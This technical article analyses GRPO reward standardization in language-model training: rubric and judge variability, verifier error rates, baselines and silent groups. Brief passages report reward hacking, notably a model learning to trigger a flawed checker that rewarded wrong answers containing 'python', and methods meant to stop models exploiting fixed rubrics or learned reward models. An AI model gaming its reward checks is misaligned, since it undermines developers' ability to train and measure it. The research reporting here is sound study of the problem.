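*RUBAS* tested how much a score depends on who wrote the rubric by scoring the same rollouts with rubrics from different writers. It used 200 agent-safety tasks with eight rollouts each and a scale from −1 to 1. Rubrics that humans had revised were generally stricter than those written by models. The average score on a task differed from the score under the human-revised rubrics by 0.11 with GPT-5.1's rubrics and by 0.14 with a large Qwen model's. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five separate times, the resulting scores differed from one another by 0.12 on average, about as much as they differed from the scores under the human-revised rubrics.

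The weights in *RUBAS* also vary by design. Safe tool use has a weight of 3.0 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, while helpfulness has a weight of 0 on harmful requests and 3.0 on harmless ones. A developer has good reasons to value different things in the two cases, but the same score then describes different behaviour in each.

Changing the judge can move scores even more. *Rubricon* (2026) had three judges mark the same saved answers against the same physician-written rubrics:

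| Judge | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

The strictest and most lenient judges score the same answers about 0.17 apart, more than five times the difference between the two models. All three judges still rate the same model higher, by roughly the same margin.

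*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that verifiers with similar overall accuracy can differ in whether their errors come mostly from accepting unmet criteria or from rejecting met ones, and that changing the underlying model shifts this balance.

Small judges cost less to run, but their reliability depends heavily on how the program extracts their verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' verdicts with GPT-4o's on science rubrics. It used macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 when it wrote out its verdicts and 0.84 when a simple classifier extracted them from its internal activations. The 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored only 0.61. GPT-4o is also an imperfect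 reference, since human auditors of a companion dataset agreed with 90.9 percent of its marks, weighted by importance.

Training with the small judge and the classifier raised a model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with the larger judge's written verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took more than ten times as much judging time.

### Separating judge noise from real differences

A judge that marks the same answer differently on different occasions creates score differences that don't reflect real differences between rollouts. You can't detect this from one round of marking. If a judge passes eight of 16 rollouts on one criterion, it may be that eight clearly meet the criterion and eight clearly don't, or that all 16 are borderline, each with a 50% chance of passing.

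The repeated marks in *RAR²* separate the two possibilities. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular rollout. The variance of the marks then splits into two parts:

Var(mark) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part of the variance comes from stable differences between rollouts, and the second from the judge's inconsistency. In the example, the total variance is 0.25 whether the rollouts are all clear-cut, so that all of it comes from real differences, or all borderline, so that all of it is noise. Averaging K marks per rollout divides the noise variance by K and does not change the variance from real differences. If real differences account for 20 percent of the variance in single marks, they account for 56 percent in averages of five.

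*RAR²* averages repeated marks for each criterion, then drops the criteria whose averaged marks still look mostly like noise, unless the evidence is too weak to decide. Compared with averaging alone, dropping these criteria raised the HealthBench score from 46.2 to 49.7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 69.7 to 74.3 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages of three runs, and the gains are several times the variation between runs.

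Yazdani and colleagues found far less inconsistency in their judge, GPT-5.5, whose individual marks disagreed with the consensus of three 1.27 percent of the time. That figure is a share of marks, while the 40 percent of unstable signals in *RAR²* is a share of criteria, and the judges were different models. Still, the gap suggests that judge noise varies a lot between training setups.

### False positives and false negatives in answer checks

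Answer checks also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

The error rates also depend on the prompt. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers accepted 78 percent of correct answers on a harder mathematics dataset and less than 60 percent on general science questions. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted 22.2 percent of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, and it did worst on answers that were lists or text. A 0 on a physics question is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a 0 on an arithmetic problem.

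A problem's difficulty can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without a reference answer rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The size of the stored answer can also matter. One checker accepted answers that were off by one, but only when the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

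### Which errors cancel?

GRPO avoids much of this problem because its advantages don't depend on the level of a group's scores. An error that adds the same amount to every rollout's score, such as a judge's uniform leniency, cancels. The *Rubricon* results are consistent with this, since the judges disagreed much more about the level of the scores than about the difference between models. The shifts in *RUBAS* are also changes in level, because that comparison averaged the eight rollouts' scores before measuring how far apart the rubrics were. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often a different rubric would change the order of the rollouts.

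For random errors in a right-or-wrong check, part of the effect cancels. Let r be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate. The average score the checker gives is

f + (1 − f − m) r

Suppose a grader accepts a fraction f = 0.1 of wrong rollouts and rejects a fraction m = 0.2 of correct ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, correct rollouts then average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. Centering removes the 0.1 that both averages share, but the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) call this gap J. In their analysis, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero. But J describes averages, and within a single group, random errors affect some rollouts and not others,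 so centering can't remove them.

An error that affects a whole prompt doesn't necessarily cancel either. If a checker can't read the format of any correct answer to a question, it gives every rollout a 0, right or wrong. The model learns nothing from such a silent group, where all the rewards are equal. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

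Errors that depend on what a rollout contains can do more damage. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when a criterion has two requirements, weak judges often credit a rollout that meets only one, so it gets the same credit as a rollout that meets both. Weak unit tests likewise accept the same wrong program every time it appears. This did little measurable harm in Zhang's experiment, where the models trained on the two sets of tests were only 0.20 percentage points apart on new tasks after 400 steps. But in an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers built a checker that rewarded wrong answers if they contained the keyword "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

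The kinds of reward differ in how firmly they fix the zero, the top and the unit of the scale:

| Reward | Zero | Top | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | Fairly firm: no match, though some correct answers fail | Firm: matches the stored answer | Firm as a claim (wrong to right), but not as a measure of quality |
| Fraction of unit tests | Firm: passes no test | Depends on how thorough the tests are | Weak: one test counts for more when there are fewer |
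| Rubric fraction | Fairly firm: the judge finds no criterion met | Fairly firm: the judge finds every criterion met | Weak: varies with the length, weights and difficulty of the list |
| Judge's overall rating | Weak: the lowest rating this judge gives | Weak: the highest rating this judge gives | Weak: nothing fixes the size of a step |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | None: an arbitrary constant for each prompt | None: no maximum | Fairly firm: one point means predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 |

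## What exactly does standardizing within a group remove?

Suppose a developer rescales and shifts the rewards on one prompt, so that every reward r in the group becomes ar + c, where a is any positive number and c is any number. GRPO's advantages for that group stay the same. This holds even if the developer picks a different a and c for every prompt in the training set.

### The proof

Take a group with mean reward μ and standard deviation s, where s is above zero. Replacing each r by ar + c turns the mean into aμ + c. The standard deviation measures distances from the mean. Adding c moves the rewards and the mean together, so it changes no distance, while multiplying by a stretches every distance by a. The new standard deviation is therefore as, and the new advantage of rollout i is

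(arᵢ + c − (aμ + c)) / (as) = a(rᵢ − μ) / (as) = (rᵢ − μ) / s

which is the old advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025) writes out the same algebra, and *ViRA* (2026) states the result for constants that differ from group to group. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked it numerically by rescaling and shifting the rewards of saved groups, and found no systematic change in the training coefficients.

Both constants must be the same for every rollout in the group. A bonus for one rollout, or a heavier weight on one criterion, changes the advantages. The cancellation is slightly inexact in software, because programs add a small number ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical ε, such as 0.000001, this matters only when the scores are almost tied.

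Three groups of four rollouts show how much can disappear:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

The second group is the first with 0.7 added to every score, and the third is the first multiplied by ten, minus 1. If these are rubric scores, the best rollouts in the first group meet a fifth of the criteria by weight, while the worst in the second meet four fifths. GRPO still gives the 0.2s the same positive advantage as the 0.9s, and the 0.8s the same negative advantage as the 0.1s.

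Standardization preserves the order of the rollouts and the relative spacing of their scores. If one gap between scores is five times another, it is still five times as large afterward. But the advantages always average zero, and *ViRA* points out that their squares average 1 unless all the rewards are equal. In a group of two, only the order remains, so the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whether they scored 0.50 and 0.51 or 0 and 1.

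### Losing the level and losing the unit

Centering alone would turn the first two groups into −0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05, and the third into −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5. This removes the difference in level between the first two groups, but the third group's advantages are still ten times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale.

Removing the level only scales the expected gradient by the fixed factor (G − 1)/G, by the baseline identity. The training objective is therefore still the mean pass rate when right-or-wrong rewards are only centered, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms.

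The division has a different effect because the divisor varies between prompts. In the table, the division multiplies the centered rewards by 20 in the first two groups and by 2 in the third. A training step adds up the gradients from many prompts, so these unequal factors can change the direction of the total step as well as its length. Dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number would change only the length, as *ViRA* notes, because the ratio between any two advantages would stay the same.

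With right-or-wrong rewards, questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives them extra weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They add that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually across a whole batch. Tülu 3 also normalized across the batch.

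A developer can keep the reward's original unit by turning off the division by the group's standard deviation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a setting for this and warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the raw reward scale. The updates therefore reflect everything the developer built into that scale, intentionally or not. With graded scores such as rubric fractions, leaving the division on can also magnify trivial differences.

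### Deliberate scaling that cancels

This invariance can cancel changes that developers deliberately make to a reward's scale. For example, Gunjal and colleagues introduced division by total rubric weight to make scores comparable between long and short rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

Their method leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't learn to exploit one fixed list. The total weight of the remaining criteria changes from step to step, which raises the question of what to divide by. Let cᵢ be the weight that rollout i earned and Z the divisor. As long as every rollout in the group has the same Z,

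(cᵢ/Z − mean(c/Z)) / std(c/Z) = (cᵢ − mean(c)) / std(c)

Dividing each rollout's points by the remaining weight, by its expected value or by nothing gives the same advantages. In the five-item sodium bicarbonate rubric, with a total weight of 3.9, four rollouts that earn 2.6, 1.9, 1.9 and 2.6 points score 0.67, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.67. Their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1 whether computed from the points or the scores. The divisor cancels because the whole group is marked on the same criteria. Yang and colleagues draw one random selection of criteria per group, since rollouts marked on different parts of the rubric would not be comparable.

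Dividing by total weight still makes a rubric score readable, and it would affect training if the program centered the scores without standardizing them. Standardizing preserves the relative weights within a rubric, so an Essential item with a weight of 1.0 still counts more than three times as much as an Optional item with a weight of 0.3.

In a second example, the cancelled scaling was the whole purpose of the method. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, wanted to stop reinforcement learning from improving a model's first attempts at the expense of the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. One remedy is to maximize pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They proved that, when training includes a KL penalty, ordinary single-attempt training reaches the same optimal model if the reward on each prompt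 is multiplied by

k(1 − p*)^(k−1)

Here p* is the optimal model's pass rate on that prompt. For k = 4, the reward for a correct answer is 2.05 when p* is 0.2 and 0.004 when p* is 0.9. The reward on the harder prompt is 512 times as large, which directs training towards hard prompts.

But the multiplier is the same for every rollout on a prompt, so GRPO cancels it. Matrenok and colleagues show this in an appendix and give ways to avoid it. A developer can multiply the advantages after standardizing them, or drop the division and keep only the centering. If the training loss includes a KL penalty, the developer can instead vary its strength from prompt to prompt.

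A nonlinear transformation of graded scores still has an effect after standardizing, because it changes the relative spacing of scores within the group. Matrenok and colleagues used one on a programming task where the reward was the fraction of tests passed. GRPO with the transformed reward gained slightly less than ordinary GRPO when the model had one attempt, but did better when it had many. Right-or-wrong rewards take only two values, so any transformation that keeps correct above wrong only shifts and rescales them, and GRPO removes both changes.

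Standardizing can cancel a small coefficient in the same way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that received a small extra reward at each step, based on their own predictions. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, differences in the extra reward could account for most of the spread. Dividing by that spread then cancelled the small coefficient meant to keep the extra reward minor. In these experiments, which standardized over as many as 200 steps at once, the resulting advantages reached 5 to 9 in size.

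### What survives when answers are only right or wrong

With rewards of 1 and 0, and k correct rollouts in a group of G, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the two advantages that follow:

correct rollout: +√((G − k)/k)

wrong rollout: −√(k/(G − k))

For a group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Centered: correct, wrong | Standardized: correct, wrong |
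|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88, −0.13 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.38, −2.65 |

The pass rate therefore still affects the update. In a group of eight responses, a lone success is strongly reinforced, while a success is only weakly reinforced if six others also succeed. This difference comes from centering, which gives the lone success an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies the advantages of both successes and failures by about 3 when one or seven responses succeed, and by 2 when four do.

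If a group contains both right and wrong answers, you can still identify the correct rollouts from the advantages, because only theirs are positive. But you can't recover the overall level of graded rubric scores, since advantages of −1, −1, +1, +1 could come from scores around 0.15 or around 0.85.

The numbers a developer assigns to right and wrong don't change the advantages. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses +1 and −1 and gets the same advantages as 1 and 0 would give. The size of Tülu 3's reward of 10 would normally not matter in GRPO either, because GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, after computing the advantages. If a developer puts the penalty inside the reward, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward and the penalty together, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out.

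*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* also warns that the only correct rollout in a group may be correct by luck. A model that guesses among four options will get exactly one of eight rollouts right about 27 percent of the time, and the correct guess then receives the largest advantage a correct rollout in a group of eight can have.

### How large is the update?

Write g₊ for the average of ∇ log π over the correct rollouts in a group, and g₋ for the average over the wrong ones. The update from one prompt is the average, over all G rollouts, of each advantage times its gradient. The k correct rollouts contribute k × √((G − k)/k) × g₊, which simplifies to √(k(G − k)) g₊. The wrong ones contribute −√(k(G − k)) g₋. Dividing the sum by G gives

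update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (g₊ − g₋)

The bracket is the direction that favours correct rollouts over wrong ones, and the factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) use this formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Bay and Yearick (2026) call it the group-standard-deviation identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

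GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but the standard deviation still ends up as a multiplier. With centering alone, the factor is k(G − k)/G², which is the standard deviation squared, and the division cancels only one of the two copies. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.25 for an even split and 0.11 for a single success, so a group with a single success counts 44 percent as much as an evenly split one. After the division, the factors are 0.5 and 0.33, and the group with a single success counts 66 percent as much.

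This reconciles two descriptions of GRPO that seem to conflict. Bay and Yearick write that evenly split groups produce the strongest updates, while Liu and colleagues object that very easy and very hard questions get too much weight. Evenly split groups do have the largest factor, but dividing by the standard deviation reduces the gap between them and the other groups.

Bay and Yearick describe the factor as the length of the update, which is right for their simplified model, where g₊ − g₋ always equals 1, but not in general. Suppose the gradients of different rollouts have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles, which is plausible in a network with billions of parameters. An average over one rollout is then longer than an average over four, and this offsets the smaller factor. Every group with mixed results would produce an update of about the same length, and the factor would describe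 only the part of the update that doesn't average out as noise.

### A different objective

In a very large group, the share of correct rollouts is close to the pass rate p, and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Centering alone follows the gradient of p. Standardization follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts in place of the average of p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived this, and so did Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Both derivations assume right-or-wrong rewards and rollouts from the current model, and they leave out clipping and any KL penalty.

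The new objective rises fastest when a prompt's pass rate is near 0 or 1. Raising a pass rate from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.64 to the objective, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 1, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.20. All three improvements increase the mean pass rate by the same amount.

When prompts share parameters, this weighting can reverse the direction of an update. For example, a small parameter change might raise the pass rate on prompt A from 0.5 by 0.010 and lower it on prompt B from 0.05 by 0.006. The mean pass rate goes up. But the arcsine objective gives prompt A a weight of 2.0 and prompt B a weight of 4.6, so the weighted gain of 0.020 is smaller than the weighted loss of 0.028, and training would move the parameters in the opposite direction.

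Groups of realistic size have a much milder effect. The formula Davis and Recht give for finite groups implies that the weight on a prompt never exceeds √(G − 1), however rarely the model solves it. The weight is what GRPO assigns to a small improvement in the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Centering only, G = 8 | Standardized, G = 8 | Standardized, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
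| 0.1 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With groups of eight, the change in the example would still count as an improvement (0.019 against 0.015). This is because a prompt with a very low pass rate rarely produces a mixed group, and extra weight on the few mixed groups can't make up for all the others. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, and 69 at a pass rate of 0.05, for the expected update to reach 95 percent of its large-group value.

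Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of objective matters much in principle. With one prompt, maximizing the pass rate p is the same problem as maximizing any increasing function of p. With many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve them all, every such objective has the same optimum, a pass rate of 1 on every prompt. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task, and write that they see no reason to prefer any transformation over plain p. The weights matter when the model can't solve every prompt at once, or when training stops before it has solved them, as in most real training.

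By the same analysis, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is even steeper near p = 0 and p = 1. A large ε in the divisor brings the objective back towards p.

### Silent groups

If all eight rollouts on a prompt are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and centering leaves eight zeros. The optimizer therefore receives the same input from a prompt the model has mastered as from one it can't solve. A group of G rollouts is uniform in this way with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. For groups of eight, that is less than 1 percent at a pass rate of 0.5 and 66 percent at 0.05. With centering alone, uniform groups don't bias the expected gradient, because the factor (G − 1)/G already accounts for them, but they waste the computation used to generate them. Larger groups are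 uniform less often, except when the pass rate is exactly 0 or 1. As *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes, no method of choosing prompts can create a gradient where the model never succeeds. If the training loss includes a separate KL penalty, that penalty still acts on prompts with uniform groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that it dominated the update on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either always or never in 512 attempts.

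A group produces no gradient whether all its rollouts fail or all succeed, but the two cases mean very different things to a developer. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, across training checkpoints, performance was lower when every rollout failed on a larger share of problems. This is a correlation, but it shows that a group's average reward, which standardizing removes, carries information about how training is going. Groups with no gradient can also become very common, reaching 85 percent at the worst point of one run in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026).

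### How much does this matter on real problems?

The size of these effects depends on how many prompts are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with the pass rate of the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0 percent of the problems and always solved 7.2 percent. They then calculated how the total gradient weight would be divided among problems of different difficulty in very large groups:

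| Problems | Centering only | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

In the limit of large groups, standardization nearly doubles the share going to the extremes. The increase was much smaller when Bay and Yearick simulated training with groups of eight, from 14.3 percent with centering to 17.0 percent with standardization.

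Silent groups are a bigger effect at that size. The expected share of silent groups on Big-Math falls slowly as groups grow:

| Rollouts per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent, close to the 44 percent from the formula. Both figures are for one fixed model on an unfiltered collection of problems. A developer who removes problems that are too easy or too hard would start with fewer silent groups.

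The simulated training covered 6,000 prompts with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 with standardization and 0.88 with centering alone. Part of that gap may be due to faster training, since the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The share of silent groups rose towards 100 percent as the simulated model mastered more prompts.

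The simulation contained no language model. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one prompt could not hurt another. The simulation confirms the formulas for update sizes and silent groups, but it can't show what the extra weight on extreme prompts does when thousands of prompts share the same parameters. Bay and Yearick say the natural next test is a full language-model run.

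## Why standardize scores that already share a scale, and what does it buy?

Group standardization comes from an algorithm that its designers used with a learned reward model. Developers kept the formula when they replaced the reward model with answer checks and rubrics, whose scores already run from 0 to 1.

### How the formula passed to answer checks and rubrics

Shao and colleagues justify GRPO by the memory and compute a critic requires, the difficulty of training one, and the "comparative nature" of reward models. These are reasons to subtract the group mean. The paper gives no separate argument for dividing by the standard deviation, which it presents as a step in the calculation.

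The remark about comparisons only loosely fits their own reward model, because they based its training data on whether answers were correct rather than on people's choices between two answers. A model can learn how good an answer is overall from correctness labels, but not from comparisons within a prompt.

One experiment compares GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores the wrong ones, which is the same as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. GRPO did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But the GRPO run also used the reward model's graded scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much centering or division contributed.

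A year later, the same company published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained to reason at length before answering. The developers trained its first version, R1-Zero, with fixed rules that gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for the required format. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model can learn to exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes substantial compute. R1-Zero therefore had no reward model with the "comparative nature" that Shao and colleagues had cited, but its advantage formula still divided by the standard deviation. Trained with 16 rollouts per question, R1-Zero improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

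The R1 developers' case for GRPO over PPO again concerns the critic. They add that a model that reasons at length often revises what it wrote, so a critic can hardly predict the final reward from a partial answer. Their comparison of the two algorithms gives no new reason to standardize rule-based scores. Hou (2026) notes in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that R1 and its open replications popularized training on verifiable rewards.

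Gunjal and colleagues also standardized their rubric rewards within each prompt, although doing so cancels their division by total weight. Their judge marks each rollout against written criteria, not against other rollouts, so the argument that standardization suits the comparative nature of reward models doesn't apply here either.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reason in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a study of common reinforcement-learning techniques. They argue that emphasizing the differences between answers to the same prompt keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. This is a good argument for comparing those answers with each other, but centering the scores does that without dividing by the standard deviation.

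### Which benefits come from centering alone?

Standardization combines centering with division, and the two operations have different benefits:

| Benefit | Operation responsible |
|---|---|
| No critic to store or train | Centering |
| Less noise in the gradient | Centering |
| A judge's uniform leniency or strictness cancels | Centering |
| A judge's narrow or wide use of the scale cancels | Division |
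| Step size doesn't depend on the reward's range | Division |
| Extra weight on prompts with extreme pass rates | Division |
| Tasks with different scales count about equally | Division |

Removing the critic saves a lot of computation but may not improve the final model much. The R1 developers compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. The parameter λ controls how much each token's advantage relies on the critic's predictions for later tokens. At λ = 1, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward the rollout earns, so the critic serves only as a baseline. In this one comparison, GRPO's main benefits over well-tuned PPO were that it needed less computation and less tuning.

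A developer can also avoid a critic by subtracting a fixed number from every reward, so the case for the group mean depends on how much noise it removes compared with alternatives like this.

### How much noise does the mean remove?

Each rollout contributes (r − b) ∇ log π to the gradient, where b is the baseline. Assume that the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to the reward. The noise then depends on the average square of the multiplier r − b. For a right-or-wrong reward with pass rate p, this average is

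E[(r − b)²] = p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every baseline, and (p − b)² is the amount added by choosing a baseline other than the pass rate.

| Pass rate | No baseline | Fixed baseline of 0.5 | Baseline equal to the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The expected gradient is the same in every column, so a smaller number means a more precise estimate from the same number of rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.9, training without a baseline needs about ten times as many rollouts as training with the pass rate as the baseline. At a pass rate of 0.1, using the pass rate as the baseline hardly helps, because nine in ten rollouts are wrong and these contribute nothing when there is no baseline. A fixed baseline of 0.5 gives a less precise estimate on such a prompt than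 no baseline, because every wrong rollout then contributes with a multiplier of −0.5.

A real group gives only an estimate of the pass rate. Using the mean of the other G − 1 rollouts as the baseline raises the average square to p(1 − p) × G/(G − 1). For a pass rate of 0.1, this is 0.103 with groups of eight and 0.12 with groups of four, both higher than the 0.1 with no baseline. The group mean therefore reduces noise mainly on prompts the model often solves, and it becomes more useful as training raises the pass rates.

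The assumption about gradient size holds only approximately. For example, if wrong answers tend to be longer and have larger gradients, the best baseline is somewhat below the pass rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation does little to reduce the noise on a single prompt, because it multiplies the useful part of the gradient and the noise by the same number. But it makes the noise more similar across prompts. In the table's last column, the average square is 0.25 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.09 for the other two. After the division, it is 1 for all three.

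Larger groups estimate the pass rate better, but the measured gains are modest. Niu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO, and its average score on eight mathematics benchmarks was 54.1 percent with groups of 4, 54.3 percent with groups of 8 and 55.4 percent with groups of 16. They attribute the improvement mainly to fewer silent groups.

### What happens with a fixed baseline?

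Niu and colleagues also compared the group mean with a fixed baseline. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, and the SimpleRL collection of mathematics problems. In the GRPO test, they replaced the group mean with 0.5, so a correct rollout was always half a point above the baseline and a wrong one half a point below.

Their plots show a clear drop in performance with the fixed baseline. The truncation rate, the share of rollouts that reach the length limit before finishing, became unstable, and accuracy declined late in training. They found similar problems when they gave their own ranking-based method a fixed baseline of 1, and they conclude that absolute baselines are unsuitable for long training runs.

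The variance formula suggests one reason for the late decline. At a pass rate of 0.5, a fixed baseline of 0.5 works as well as the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.9, the average squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.25 with the fixed baseline and 0.09 with the pass rate, so the fixed baseline gives nearly three times as much noise. But Niu and colleagues did not measure gradient noise, and their description doesn't specify whether they kept the division by the standard deviation. If they did, groups whose rewards were all equal would have had enormous advantages. Subtracting a fixed baseline from those rewards doesn't give zero, and because their standard deviation is zero, the result would have been divided by a tiny number.

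Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found the opposite. They gave every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, which is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from a reward of 0 or 1 and doubling the result. They compared this rule with standardization by training the model Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They call the standardized version DrGRPO, a name that usually refers to centering without division, but their version does divide by the standard deviation. The table shows average accuracy on the test problems, with the range over repeated runs in brackets. The untrained model scored 25.5 percent.

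| Rollouts per group | Standardized | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (26.5–30.6) | 73.8% (64.6–90.1) |
| 8 | 81.7% (80.9–82.2) | 85.8% (82.6–93.6) |

Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to silent groups. In one standardized run with groups of four, 69 percent of the groups were silent, and most of those contained only wrong answers. With the fixed baseline, a group of wrong answers still changes the model by making each of those answers less likely. They prove that, in expectation, these all-wrong groups raise the probability that at least one of the G rollouts succeeds.

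This explanation is probably incomplete. With centering, silent groups reduce the average gradient only to a fixed fraction, (G − 1)/G, of its full size, because mixed groups supply the rest. Nie and colleagues calculate that the expected gradient is 1.4 times as large with the fixed baseline as with standardization, at a pass rate of 0.25 and with groups of four. That difference seems too small to explain a 45-percentage-point gap by itself.

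The low starting score may be part of the explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already scored 84.3 percent on GSM8K before its training on verifiable rewards, so a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026 should be able to solve many more than a quarter of these problems. It may often have failed to give its answer in the form the checker accepted, and lowering the probability of every failed output could correct this quickly. In a separate analysis, training with the fixed baseline raised the share of problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by only 2.2 points, which also suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

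The results also varied more between runs with the fixed baseline, as expected from the variance formula. With groups of eight, the standard deviation between runs was 4.0 points with the fixed baseline, compared with 0.4 points with standardization.

A fixed baseline may therefore help in a short run where most groups fail, but hurt in a longer run where the model already solves many prompts. Neither team tested this explanation. Apart from its effect on noise, a fixed baseline makes the sign of the advantage depend on a stated standard instead of on the rest of the group.

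### What does the division add?

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of the update steady. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains that very large advantages can make an update too large, while tiny ones can reduce it to almost nothing. After standardization, a learning rate that works for rewards of 0 and 1 should also work for ratings from 1 to 10.

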